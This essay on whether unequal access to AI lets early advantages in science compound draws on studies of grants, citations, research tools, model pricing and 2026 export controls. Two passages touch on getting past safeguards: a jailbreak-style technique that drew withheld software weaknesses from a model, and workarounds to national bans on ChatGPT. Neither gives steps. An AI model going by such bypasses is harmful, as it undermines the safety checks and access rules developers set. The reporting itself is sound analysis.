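A grant brings both money and prestige, so it is hard to tell which one helps a scientist later. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012), in *Matthew*, isolated the effect of prestige by studying papers that scientists had published before receiving an honour. An honour cannot improve a paper that is already in print, so any extra citations must come from more readers noticing it or from readers seeing it differently.

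Azoulay and colleagues studied 424 scientists who were honoured between 1984 and 2003 with appointment as investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder of biomedical research in the United States. For each paper these scientists had published before their appointment, the study looked for a matching paper by a scientist who had won an early-career prize but not this appointment. The match had to come from the same journal and year, have a similar number of authors, and have nearly the same citation history up to the appointment. The study found matches for 3,636 of 7,469 papers.

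Across all these papers, the appointment made little difference. Papers that were already at least two years old showed no visible gain. Papers from the year just before the appointment received about three more citations than their twins in the following year, a lead that grew to 24 over ten years, when the average twin had 68. Grant's *The HHMI Bump* reports that the published version of the study found a smaller effect, a 12% increase for papers that appeared just before the appointment.

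Scientists who were already famous gained least. Papers published the year before appointment gained about 2.9 citations a year if the investigator was less cited and about 0.3 if the investigator was well cited. Papers on newer topics and papers in less prominent journals also gained more. Azoulay and colleagues think readers rely on a prize when they have little else to judge by. If so, each further honour adds less attention than the one before, which makes advantages less likely to compound at the top.

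Everyone in this comparison was already successful, including those who wrote the twin papers, so the results may not apply to unknown researchers. The design also leaves out the effects of the better equipment, students and colleagues that an appointment brings, which may matter more than readers' opinions of old papers.

### Why rising concentration does not prove compounding

The most cited scientists' share of citations has grown. Nielsen and Andersen, in *Global citation inequality is on the rise* (2021), analysed about 26 million papers in the natural, medical and agricultural sciences. The most cited 1% of authors received 14% of all citations in 2000 and 21% in 2015, as Times Higher Education's *Elite scientists increase stranglehold on academic publishing* (2021) reported. By Nielsen and Andersen's measure, concentration rose by 28.9% in clinical medicine and 1.3% in mathematics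 but fell by 7% in computer and information sciences, where they had only about 15,000 papers.

Compounding would produce such a trend, but so would several other processes, such as lasting differences in ability. Suppose Ines has always written better papers than Tomas, and her past citations bring her no new ones. If better search tools then help readers find the best papers, her share of citations rises without any compounding.

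Growth in a field can have the same effect. Suppose a field has 1,000 authors and 10,000 citations, with 140 citations for each of the top ten authors and 100 for each of the next five. The top 1% is ten authors, who hold 14% of the citations. If 500 newcomers arrive with one citation each, the top 1% becomes fifteen authors, who hold about 18%, although no established author's count has changed. Nielsen and Andersen also drew random samples from later years to match the number of authors in 2000. This checks the effect of the number of authors, but a random sample would still contain the same proportion of newcomers.

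Joint authorship can also concentrate citations. Suppose ten scientists each write one paper and each paper gets ten citations, so each scientist has a tenth of the total. If one of them then becomes a co-author on the other nine papers, and every author gets full credit, that scientist's share rises to 53%. If each paper's credit is divided equally among its authors, the share rises to 55%. Larger teams and the merging of fields could have contributed to the real trend, according to Aarhus University's *21 per cent of all citations go to the elite*, but nobody has yet established the link.

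*Ranking mobility and impact inequality in early academic careers* (Sun, Caccioli and Livan, 2023) examined more than five million authors in 57 disciplines who began publishing between 1986 and 2008. It ranked them by citations against others in the same discipline and starting year, first for years one to five of their careers and then for years six to ten. Over the period, it became easier to move up or down the ranking. Citation inequality among researchers with the same starting year fell until about 2003 and then began to rise. If early advantages had been compounding more strongly, mobility should have fallen and inequality should have risen.

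Both trends can be true at once. Established scientists may have gained citations at the expense of younger ones, which would raise overall concentration but not show up in a comparison of people of the same career age. Sun and colleagues also had to exclude authors who stopped publishing, and only about 20% of authors remained. Early disadvantages may have hurt the excluded authors most. Among those who remained, the top and bottom tenths changed places less than a simple model of random movement predicted. That stability is equally consistent with compounding and with lasting differences in ability.

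Another approach is to compare papers with similar content. Gomez, Herman and Parigi (2022), in *Leading countries in global science increasingly receive more citations than other countries*, used the text of nearly 20 million abstracts to estimate which countries' papers should cite each other. The leading countries increasingly received more citations than the similarity of the research would predict. This is better evidence of unequal recognition than a rising share of citations would be, although similar abstracts can describe studies of very different quality.

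Near-miss comparisons give the most direct estimate of how much of a gap comes from earlier success. In the six-funder data, early winners were 11 percentage points more likely than losers to win again, but the gap was only two or three points among applicants near the funding line. The rest probably reflects differences that existed before the decision. In the Netherlands, the €180,000 gap at the line was 40% of the €450,000 gap between the best and worst applicants. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* accepts that better researchers should win more grants, but objects to feedback that makes the differences between researchers look larger than they are.

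### How long each kind of advantage lasts

The estimates of φ in these studies already include all the ordinary feedback of a scientific career, because winners could spend their grants on the research behind their next proposals. Any feedback through AI, which is κ in the two-lab model, would add to this ordinary feedback.

For funding, the NIH study suggests a φ well below 1 among researchers who stay. In the first five years, near-miss applicants received on average $0.29 million less from the NIH than narrow winners, a gap of 0.28 standard deviations. In the next five years, the gap was 0.02. A φ of 0.95 a year is probably too high, because the gap would still have been about 0.22, which a sample of this size would probably have detected. The data are compatible with a φ of 0.8, which would have left a gap of about 0.09 that the study could easily have missed. The Dutch gap lasted longer,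 partly because the averages there include people who never applied again.

Gains in attention last longer. Three extra citations per paper in the first year and 24 over ten years imply that the yearly gain shrank by only about 5% a year (φ ≈ 0.95). But this applies only to papers from a single year, and the gain was close to zero for scientists who were already highly cited.

Staying in the competition is the most durable advantage. The near-miss group at the NIH had 11.2% fewer active scientists than the winners in the year after the decision and 11.8% fewer in the seventh year, so φ was about 1 over that period. The gap began to shrink only after that. The Dutch gap in professorships lasted at least ten years.

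An early advantage in AI would therefore last longest if it changed who wins a first grant or who stays in research. Even then, one competition may have a modest effect. If better AI raised Ines's chance of winning a Veni by ten percentage points, her chance of becoming a professor would rise by about 0.9 points, because winning raises that chance by nine points for applicants near the line. Her lead over Tomas would grow much larger only if better AI also helped her in later competitions.

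## What happened when earlier research tools became easier or harder to get

How long better AI keeps helping Ines depends partly on when Tomas gets it too, and on which of them gains more from it. Since the 1980s, a computer network, an archive of satellite images, a gaming sensor and a protein-structure predictor have each reached many more researchers within a few years. During part of that time, the computing power used for leading AI research grew beyond what most universities could get. None of these tools is a general-purpose assistant, but their histories show who published more after access changed.

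### BITNET and the middle of the rankings

BITNET was an early computer network that gave universities email and file transfer. Three institutions were connected in 1981, 66 by 1984 and 225 by 1990. In *Restructuring Research*, Agrawal and Goldfarb (2006) used the staggered connection dates for a difference-in-differences comparison. They used 16,495 papers from seven electrical engineering journals to check whether researchers at each pair of 270 American universities had written a paper together in a given year.

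After both universities in a pair had joined the network, their chance of publishing a joint paper rose by about 40% relative to pairs in which at least one had not joined. It did not rise in the years before they joined, or when only one had joined, which suggests that the network caused the increase. The absolute effect was small: about one more collaborating pair a year for every 1,500 pairs.

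Most of the gains went to middle-ranked universities. Agrawal and Goldfarb sorted the universities into three groups of 90 by how much National Science Foundation funding they had received before BITNET. Joint papers between a top and a middle university became 133% more likely. Pairs of middle universities also collaborated more, but no other combination changed significantly. Only the middle group published more in these journals overall after joining BITNET.

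Agrawal and Goldfarb think the network let universities divide up the work. A top university could win the grant and run the lasers or robots, then send the data to a middle-tier university that had the skills to analyse it. A university in the bottom group may have had too little to offer a top one. The effect was largest for pairs of top and middle-tier universities near each other, such as MIT and Northeastern, so email seems to have added to face-to-face meetings more than it replaced them.

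Evidence from other fields is similar. Ding, Levin, Stephan and Winkler (2010) found that among American life scientists, women and people at less prestigious institutions gained more from having BITNET on campus. Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger (2022), in *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation*, found that inventors with university connections also patented substantially more after BITNET arrived, mainly through new teams.

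The journal study cannot show whether research as a whole sped up, because its seven journals publish a fairly steady number of papers. Changes in funding may also have contributed to its findings. The ten largest research universities' share of federal research funding fell from 37% in 1958 to 20% in 1990, and most of the difference went to middle-ranked universities. That slow change may explain why the middle-ranked universities had the staff and equipment to benefit from the network, but it doesn't explain why collaboration rose just after each pair of universities joined. If Tomas worked at one of them, BITNET would have helped him catch up with Ines. At a bottom-ranked university, he would probably have stayed where he was while researchers at middle-ranked universities got further ahead of him.

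### Satellite images and a gaming sensor

Images from NASA's Landsat programme, the longest record of satellite observations of the Earth, were expensive for years, and the terms of sale restricted sharing. Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020), in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, studied what happened when the images became cheaper and easier to share. They matched about 24,000 publications by more than 34,000 authors to almost 3,000 locations. Better access led to more and better Landsat research, and scientists in developing countries and at lower-ranked institutions benefited disproportionately.

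The right to share may have mattered as much as the price. If ten groups study the same forest and the licence forbids sharing, each group has to buy its own copy of every image. If the licence allows sharing, one group can buy the images and give them to the others, so the poorest group pays nothing.

Microsoft launched Kinect, a motion sensor for the Xbox 360 games console, in November 2010, and hackers soon released software that let other computers use it. Researchers who wanted to track movement in three dimensions no longer needed the skill to write complicated algorithms of their own. In *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers’ Trajectories*, Furman and Teodoridis (2020) compared computer scientists and electrical engineers before and after the launch. Those who had already worked on motion sensing published more and moved into more varied topics, and both changes were larger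 among those who had not. One newcomer, who had studied sound waves, began combining audio and video to detect seizures in infants.

The Kinect results are good evidence that a cheap device can substitute for specialist skill. They do not show whether the gap between well-known and unknown researchers narrowed, because a newcomer to motion sensing could be a famous professor of acoustics. The device also did not make specialists redundant, since among researchers already in the area, those who had concentrated most on motion sensing gained most.

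### AlphaFold, a free AI tool in an unequal field

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which help explain what proteins do and how drugs might act on them. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more (Hill and Stein, 2026, *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*). Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. The first version won an international prediction contest in 2018, and in 2020 AlphaFold 2 was nearly as accurate as experiments. In July 2021 the company released the software and a database of hundreds of thousands of predicted structures for free. The database now holds more than 200 million.

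Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou (2025), in *AI-qualizing Science*, asked whether this weakened the leading universities' hold on protein research. They counted papers from 500 universities in 17 top journals and split the universities into four groups, each having produced a quarter of the papers between 2013 and 2018. The top group had 12 universities, and the bottom group had 364.

In structural biology, the bottom group's share rose from just over 24% to nearly 29% in the two years after the 2018 contest, and reached 30% by 2023. The shares of the top two groups fell to about 22% each. In other protein research, nothing changed until AlphaFold 2. The bottom group's share then rose from 26% to 30% in two years. Another version of *AI-qualizing Science* reports that lower-ranked universities also came to depend less on top-ranked partners. With BITNET, by contrast, the middle universities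 had advanced largely through such partners.

Divakaruni and colleagues did not find the same shift in the 17 journals' papers on subjects other than proteins, which AlphaFold should not have affected. They also did not find it in protein papers in less prestigious journals. These checks make it less likely that the pandemic or a general change in editors' tastes explains the result.

The timing is a more serious problem, because nearly five of the six points gained in structural biology came before July 2021, while few outsiders could yet make practical use of AlphaFold. In the study's data, the share of papers that mentioned or cited it stayed low for about three years, then climbed steeply after the database opened. Something else probably drove much of the early shift, perhaps the spread of cryo-electron microscopy, a newer way of imaging frozen proteins. In the rest of protein research,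 the timing fits an AlphaFold effect much better.

The bottom group's larger share also did not mean more papers. Structural biology shrank from about a quarter of the roughly 4,000 papers these journals published in 2013 to about a tenth of the 2,800 they published in 2024. The group's 24% share would be about 240 of the structural biology papers at the earlier total, and its 30% share about 84 at the later one. Divakaruni and colleagues write that the average university in this group nearly doubled its output, but they base this on an estimated 60% rise relative to the top group, whose own output was probably falling. Protein research had become only a fifth of what the journals published, so the shift in share amounts to about one percentage point of all their papers.

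Some of the study's figures also don't fit together well. According to its supplement, the 364 universities at the bottom averaged 0.8 structural biology papers a year each before AlphaFold, or about 290 in total, while the twelve at the top averaged 8.6 each, or about 100 in total. Groups with equal shares should have closer totals. The direction of the change may well be right, but its exact size deserves little weight.

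### Who gained among individual scientists

Scientists who were already highly cited seem to have gained most from AlphaFold 2. Yu (2026), in *The Impacts of AI at Scale*, compared structural biologists with life scientists in other fields, before and after the tool appeared. The structural biologists did not publish more papers, but citations to their new projects rose by 10% and their publications in high-impact journals by 4%. The citation gap between highly cited and less-cited researchers widened. Highly cited scientists were twice as likely to use AlphaFold 2 successfully, although it was free to everyone. Papers on protein structures also came to have more experienced lead authors on average, which may mean that newcomers were finding it harder to lead such work.

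Yu's result is compatible with gains at lower-ranked universities. Suppose two universities each employ one highly cited scientist and one little-cited one. At the stronger university they receive 50 and 10 citations a year, and at the weaker one 30 and 10. A free tool then raises the weaker university's highly cited scientist to 50 citations a year and changes nothing else. The weaker university's share of citations rises from 40% to 50%, but the two little-cited scientists' joint share falls from 20% to 17%. Whether Tomas was already well cited would matter more for him than where he worked.

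Experience still counts partly because AlphaFold did not replace experiments. Hill and Stein found that the rate at which scientists solve structures in the laboratory has hardly changed since 2021. Structural biologists use the predictions as starting templates for their own measurements, so a laboratory and the skill to run it remain valuable. The effect was larger farther from the laboratory bench, where basic research on proteins with no earlier experimental structure grew by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. Hill and Stein saw no matching rise in early drug development.

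AlphaFold also changed what people study. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) reports that a long decline in work on novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold 2 came out. Papers that cited the tool were about three times as likely as others to be about proteins whose structure nobody had solved. In principle this could favour someone like Tomas, because no established group dominates work on these proteins yet. But neither study shows whether the people who took up these proteins were newcomers or established scientists.

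Despite free access, researchers in low- and middle-income countries remain underrepresented in work that builds on AlphaFold, according to Magaña, Gopalasingam and colleagues (2026) in *Towards globally equitable bioinformatics adoption*. They blame unreliable electricity, slow internet connections and a shortage of trained staff, and add that one-off workshops rarely build lasting expertise. Several of them work at Google DeepMind or at the institute that runs the AlphaFold database with it, and they argue for more investment in training. This doesn't contradict the gains that Divakaruni and colleagues found at lower-ranked universities, because that study covered only the world's top 500.

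### Computing power for AI research

In AI research, access to the main tool, computing power, narrowed. In 2012 a neural network trained on graphics chips won a prominent image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and the field turned to deep learning, a family of methods whose results tend to improve with more computation. In *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), Ahmed and Wahed used 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences to compare who took part before and after this change. Large technology firms and elite universities (those in the top 50 of a world ranking) accounted for a growing share of AI research, while the share from universities ranked between 201 and 500 shrank. Firms published more papers on their own, and the universities they worked with were usually elite.

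Lower-ranked universities kept their computers, and computation became cheaper throughout this period, but the amount needed for a leading experiment grew faster than the price fell. If the price of a calculation halves every two years while the number of calculations in a leading experiment grows tenfold, an experiment that costs $10,000 today will have a counterpart costing $50,000 in two years and $250,000 in four. A laboratory with a steady budget of $20,000 would be able to do more computation each year but would still fall farther behind what leading experiments require.

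Computing power probably does not fully explain the divergence, because firms also had more data and paid salaries that drew researchers out of universities. Ahmed and Wahed linked the divergence to computing only indirectly, through the wording of papers. They also did not track money from one round of research to the next, so their results show that the gap widened but not that early advantages produced later ones. Such a feedback loop is plausible for firms, which can spend revenue from AI products on more chips. It is less obvious for elite universities, although a partnership with a firm may bring computing time and results that attract the next partner.

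The gap between firms and universities later became very large. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023), found that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Khandelwal and colleagues, in *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), tested what academics could train with the equipment they had. With careful engineering, the team could reproduce a one-billion-parameter model in 18 days on four graphics chips, while its developers had used 64 chips for three days. That is a large reduction in chip time, but the largest open-weight model Meta released that year had 405 billion parameters.

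Universities also differ greatly in computing power. Divakaruni and colleagues checked which universities in their sample hosted a machine on the Top500 list of supercomputers. About 51% of the top group did, against 9% of the bottom group, and the top group's machines were about six and a half times as powerful. Multiplying the two ratios gives the average university in the top group about 37 times as much of this kind of computing power as the average one in the bottom group. The list leaves out smaller clusters and rented machines, which public computing programmes can provide, so the difference in what researchers can use is probably smaller.

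AlphaFold came out of this same concentration. DeepMind had the computing power to develop it and then released the results for free, so biologists could look up a structure without owning any graphics chips. Access to a field's tools can therefore become more equal even as the ability to build them becomes less so.

### Why some tools levelled and others did not

The clearest difference between these cases is whether a richer researcher could buy more of the tool.

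| Tool | What extra money bought | What users still had to supply | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| BITNET | Little, once the campus had joined | Partners, and something to offer them | Middle-ranked universities |
| Landsat images | Much less after the price cuts | Skill in analysing images | Lower-ranked institutions and developing countries |
| Kinect | Little beyond the device | A use for motion data | Researchers new to the area |
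| AlphaFold database | Nothing | Laboratories and expertise | Lower-ranked universities and highly cited scientists |
| Computing for AI research | Larger experiments, with no obvious limit | Engineers and data | Large firms and elite universities |

An AI assistant with a flat subscription is like BITNET up to its usage limit, because everyone who pays gets about the same access. Beyond that limit, when Ines pays for the computation her agents use, it is like computing power. Only metered use lets her turn a larger grant directly into more AI, which compounding requires in the two-lab model.

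Access to the same tool can change over time. When DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, it offered outside scientists a web server with a daily limit on predictions. Six months later, it released the code for academic use. Divakaruni and colleagues warn that restricted access to future systems could reverse the gains they found.

How much a tool helps also depends on what else researchers have, and money is only part of that. The bottom third of American universities gained nothing measurable from BITNET even after joining. Researchers need less besides the assistant in mathematics, where a good problem and the ability to judge a proof may be enough, than in biology, where somebody still has to run the experiment. Tomas's position is closer to that of the Kinect newcomers if he is a mathematician, but closer to that of the universities with a network connection and no partner if he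 is a biologist without a laboratory.

The effect of skill is harder to judge, because AI assistants both replace it and require it. Kinect did a specialist's work for people who could not do it themselves, and an assistant that writes code does the same. By contrast, CRISPR, a method of editing genes, initially helped the institutions that were already at the cutting edge of genetics, according to research that Divakaruni and colleagues cite. Checking an assistant's output also takes expertise, since a plausible but wrong analysis is most dangerous to someone who can't see the error. Yu found that highly cited scientists were twice as likely to use a free tool well, which suggests that this kind of skill could outweigh equal access.

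The tools that narrowed gaps between researchers also stayed the same long enough for others to catch up. Most of the universities in the BITNET study had joined within nine years, and a late joiner got much the same email as an early one. AlphaFold 2 became available to everyone outside DeepMind at the same time, less than eight months after its success in the 2020 contest. In AI research, by contrast, each year's leading experiment needed more computing power than the last. AI assistants resemble both cases, because any one model soon becomes cheap, as motion tracking did with Kinect, but the best model keeps changing.

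## Who has which models: usage records, prices and restrictions

Tomas can chat with a good model for free. Having a strong agent work on a problem for hours costs much more, and researchers' access differs most for that kind of work.

### What a subscription buys

In late 2026 the plans that Anthropic and OpenAI sell to individuals compare roughly as follows.

| Monthly price | Anthropic's Claude | OpenAI's ChatGPT |
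|---|---|---|
| Free | Smaller models, no programming agent | Unlimited everyday text chats |
| $20 | The stronger Opus models and a programming agent; Fable at extra cost | GPT-6 Astra in the agent tools Work and Codex |
| $100 | Five times as much use, up to half of it on Fable | GPT-6 Pro (which runs on Astra) in chat, and more agent work |
| $500 | No plan listed at this price | The most use, and much faster answers |

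Fable is Anthropic's most capable model on general sale. Anthropic's Ultra plan allows twice the weekly use of its $100 Max plan. The ChatGPT details come from OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* and *ChatGPT Business models and limits*.

A single subscription is small beside a large grant. The American NIH grants that Wang and colleagues studied averaged about $260,000 a year. One subscription at $100 a month would take less than half a percent of that, though ten at $500 a month would take 23%. A researcher with no grant who lives on $500 a month would spend a fifth of that income on the $100 plan. According to Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?*, the company has no standing discounts for individuals, although eligible nonprofit organisations can get cheaper group plans. OpenAI forbids subscribers to share their login details or resell access, so poor research groups cannot split the cost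 of a subscription, as they could with Landsat images once the licence allowed it.

How much Tomas loses on the cheaper plan depends on the task. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research by agents, while Opus 5.5, which the $20 plan includes, scored 58.7%. The two were much closer on a programming test, at 49.1% and 45.5%, and Opus scored slightly higher on one rating of general office work. These scores come from each model's highest effort setting, which uses up an allowance faster, so someone on a small plan may not often get them.

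Fable 5.1, the previous version, scored 52.6% on the scientific test, so Tomas's $20 plan gives him a better research agent than Ines could get from the best Claude model on general sale one version earlier. She is less than one release ahead of him, but a single release raised the score by 22 points, so even this short lag can matter a lot.

### Paying by the token

Researchers who exceed their subscription's limits pay by the token, a piece of text that averages a little less than a word. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens it reads and $40 per million it writes. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra, and $2 and $10 for GPT-6.2 Sol.

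Suppose Ines has an agent try forty approaches to a problem overnight, and each attempt reads 20 million tokens and writes 2 million (invented figures). With Fable 5.2, each attempt costs $160 for reading and $80 for writing, or $240, so all forty cost $9,600. But agents reread the same files many times, and Anthropic charges only $0.20 per million tokens for text it has kept in a temporary store. If 18 of the 20 million tokens come from the store, each attempt costs about $100 and all forty cost about $4,000, before any charge for storing the text. A researcher who knows how to set this up gets more than twice as many attempts for the same money, so differences in how well researchers use a model can lead to differences in how much use they can afford.

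One such night a week, at $4,000 each, would cost $208,000 a year, or four fifths of an average NIH grant in the study. The Max plan includes $100 a month of credit for per-token use, enough for one attempt. The forty attempts would cost about $1,000 with GPT-6.2 Sol.

Whether forty attempts are worth paying for depends on how likely each one is to succeed. If each has a 5% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 5% with one attempt, 19% with four and 87% with forty. Going from forty to four hundred adds only another 13 percentage points. Extra money therefore helps someone who can afford only a few attempts much more than someone who can already afford dozens. In practice, attempts by the same model are not independent, because it may make the same mistake each time, so the chance that at least one of forty succeeds is probably lower than 87%.

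Customers can also pay for speed. OpenAI takes 40% off the price of GPT-6.2 Astra for eligible requests that can wait up to eight hours, and charges three times the standard price for its fastest service. A million output tokens therefore cost $24 with the discount and $120 with the fastest service, which will rise to six times the standard price, or $240, in March 2027. Most research can wait eight hours, but speed matters more when researchers are competing to be first with a result.

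Other limits may also reduce the benefit of more use. Many groups in the survey by Codreanu and colleagues have a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. For them, another night of AI-generated ideas, at $4,000, may be worth less than a week with a technician.

### Permission to use a model

Even biologists who can pay for Fable 5.2 do not always get it, because Anthropic's safeguards send many biology questions to an older, weaker model, Opus 5. The same knowledge could help someone make a biological weapon. Life scientists can apply for adjusted safeguards through a verification programme. OpenAI similarly limits its life-science model, GPT-6 Rosalind, to approved customers, and it offered two earlier Rosalind models only to some organisations on its Enterprise plan. Developers have a serious reason for such checks, but a well-known institute can probably prove that its work is legitimate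 more easily than an independent researcher can.

When researchers get access through an employer, other people's choices affect which models they can use. Anthropic's Team plan includes Fable only on its more expensive "premium" seats, so the head of a laboratory might buy one for a senior postdoc and ordinary seats for the students. On OpenAI's Enterprise plan, researchers can use GPT-6 Pro only if their organisation has switched it on. Researchers at two universities with the same licence can therefore have different models.

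The rules on how research money can be spent can matter as much as the amount. Suppose Tomas wins a grant for travel and equipment, and his funder does not let him spend any of it on tokens. A bigger grant then buys him no more AI, so the feedback from money to AI in the two-lab model is zero. Billing can also be an obstacle. OpenAI bills its Pro subscriptions monthly and does not accept payment for several months in advance, so a group cannot use money left at the end of one grant to pay for the following year's subscription.

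These arrangements make it hard to find out who has the best access. The lower rate of AI use among women that Eads and Dokshin cite, for example, could come from attitudes, fewer paid seats or both. To tell which, an investigator would need records of each researcher's seats, spending, gender, career stage and institution.

### The models scientists name in their papers

Published papers are another record of who uses which models, because authors often name the models they used to produce their results. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 522,000 papers that cited at least one of 1,629 foundation models, which are large models that their developers train once and others adapt to many tasks. The researchers used a language model to classify, from the sentences around each citation, whether the paper's authors had used the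 cited model or only mentioned it, and then corrected for the classifier's errors.

By this measure, the share of all papers that used a foundation model rose from 0.06% in 2016 to 1.5% in 2024. It was 38% in linguistics and 19% in computer science. Nearly three quarters of the models scientists used in 2024 had fewer than a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), while nearly three quarters of the models developers built that year had at least a billion. In 2015, the average model scientists used had 5.4 times as many parameters as the average model developers built that year. By 2024, the average model developers built had 6.9 times as many as the average one scientists used.

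Trišović and colleagues suggest that larger models are too expensive or too difficult for many scientists to run. That is plausible, but many scientists may also not have needed one. Vision models, which sort or measure images, made up 62% of all use, and a small model may count cells in a microscope image as well as a large one. The models were also old, averaging 3.3 years in linguistics and chemistry papers and 6.0 years in physics papers. When scientists use a model they chose years ago and it still does the job, that is weak evidence of an access gap.

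Papers that used larger models tended to appear in more prominent journals. Since 2020, after adjusting for field and year, papers using a model ten times as large have appeared in journals with an impact factor (roughly, the average citations per recent article) 0.9 higher, and have received 1.2 times as many citations. But model size accounts for no more than about 9% of the variation in impact factor, and well-funded groups can more easily both run large models and publish in prominent journals. Even if the relationship were entirely causal, closing the 6.9-fold gap in model size would raise the impact factor by only about 0.75.

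*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) provides more recent data. Dunivin searched 21 million articles published up to June 2026 and found 157,446 that used a language model as a research instrument or studied one. Dunivin then separated the papers that used only one family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT or Alibaba's Qwen, from those that used several, often to compare them. The single-family papers are better evidence of which models researchers prefer or can get.

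Among these single-family papers, GPT's share fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in the first half of 2026. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, reached 44.0%. Chinese models made up 60.5% of open-weight use, and Qwen alone appeared in 22.0% of single-family papers. The share of the American Llama models fell from 12.0% in 2025 to 8.6%.

Much of the shift took place in China. After adjusting for differences between papers, Dunivin estimates that 52.1% of the 2026 papers from Chinese institutions used open-weight models (37.1% Chinese and 15.0% other), compared with 27.7% of papers with no visible link to China (9.2% Chinese and 18.5% other). Dunivin mentions cost, language, performance and platform availability as possible reasons, but the data cannot separate them.

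Neither study measures which assistant a scientist uses from day to day. Trišović and colleagues count a model only if a paper cites it, and many people who ask a chatbot to fix their code do not cite it. Dunivin removed statements in which authors disclose AI help with their writing or programming. In a sample of 150 such statements, only 9% described a model used as an instrument or an object of study.

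Dunivin's own methods show how much this can matter. A programming agent running GPT-5.5 drew up the first list of models to search for, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Chinese open-weight model, labelled thousands of passages. SciBERT, a much smaller language model, was then trained on those labels and used to classify the articles. A researcher working this way has access to a frontier assistant but uses a small model for most of the material, because running the best model on millions of articles would cost far too much. Apart from price, an open model has the advantage that other researchers can keep a copy and repeat the work after a company withdraws its own models. If Ines published such a study, she might name the same open model as Tomas, and the two would look equal in Dunivin's data.

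### Getting around a national ban

Bao and colleagues found that scientists used ChatGPT more in countries where OpenAI did not offer it, and that use was highest in China. China produced more than 80% of the preprints from the restricted countries, so the result provides little evidence about Iran or Russia.

Use may be higher in the restricted countries because scientists who write in a second language have more use for a tool that polishes English. To test whether the ban had still reduced use, the researchers compared Asian countries where English is not an official language. Use was again higher in the restricted ones. This makes a large effect from the ban less likely, although Chinese scientists may have wanted the tool more than their neighbours for other reasons.

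Chinese alternatives probably don't explain the result either. The gap had appeared by early February 2023, when ChatGPT was the only major chatbot available, and the first large Chinese chatbot did not open to the general public until the end of August. Classifier errors would have made the gap on arXiv, a large preprint site, look smaller than it was. The classifier wrongly flagged 4.5% of older arXiv preprints from countries with legal access, compared with 2.8% of those from other countries.

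At the time, opening an account required only an IP address and a phone number from a permitted country. Many people could share one account without reaching its limits, because a chatbot can polish an abstract in about 400 tokens. Polishing one would cost less than two cents even at the current price of Fable 5.2. The agent run in the earlier example writes 2 million tokens, enough to polish 5,000 abstracts, and would soon reach a shared account's limits.

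Agents also generate more activity for a developer to notice. In July 2024 OpenAI added further blocks after repeatedly detecting automated requests from China. Anthropic now keeps what customers send to Fable for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse, and these records could also help it find forbidden accounts. A chatbot user who loses an account can open another, but a researcher whose agent stops after three days may lose the work in progress. The workarounds of 2023 therefore probably work much less well for long agent runs, though large resellers might still sell access for such runs at a higher price. By 2026 researchers in China also had less need for a workaround, because they could download capable Chinese models for free, though these were some months behind the best closed models.

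### The June 2026 export controls

In June 2026 the US government briefly restricted access to a frontier model by nationality. Anthropic had released two versions of the model on 9 June. It put Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, on general sale and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer, to a small number of partners who defend computer systems. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

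The company could not immediately check its customers' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Its other models stayed available. The government was concerned that people could get around Fable's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found a way to ask the model for software weaknesses that it was supposed to withhold. Anthropic argued that weaker models sold to the public could find the same weaknesses.

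The controls ended in stages, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed the 30 June decision on X. Fable 5 returned to users around the world on 1 July. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless programming requests than before.

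Because the shutdown applied to everyone, it opened almost no gap between ordinary researchers in different countries. If the company had been able to check nationality, an American researcher in Boston would have kept Fable 5, while a Spanish colleague with the same employer and budget would have lost it. Universities might also have had to control who uses the tools they run themselves. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that letting foreign employees use a controlled model, even indirectly through an internal tool, can count as an export.

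A restriction this short would rarely determine how a career turns out. In the earlier example of a race to solve a problem that needs the new model, a 19-day head start would raise Ines's chance of being first from 50% to only about 55%, while a six-month head start would raise it to 82%. A longer restriction, or one reimposed with each new model, would matter much more.

Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to approved partners. The British defence institute RUSI saw the episode as evidence that users in allied countries can lose a frontier model overnight. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* predicts that such restrictions will push other countries to use open-weight models and build their own. Dunivin's data end in the month of the order, too early to test this prediction.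 Up to then, researchers without links to China had not moved decisively to open-weight models.

### Will access become scarcer?

Shortly before the June order, Leicht argued in *Cut Off* that the time when anyone could buy the best AI was ending. He gave three reasons. Developers will hold back models that could help attackers, and will restrict customers who might use a model's answers to train a cheap copy. Computing power is limited, so each new customer leaves less capacity for others, which isn't the case with ordinary software. And once the US government helps decide who gets a model, it may use that power in trade disputes as well as for security.

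Leicht expects each new model to go first to the government, then to trusted American firms, and within a few months to everyone else. By then, Leicht predicts, most people will not be able to afford enough tokens to use it well, and a better model will already be going through the same stages. The constant delay alone would not make Ines's lead compound, but the price of enough tokens could.

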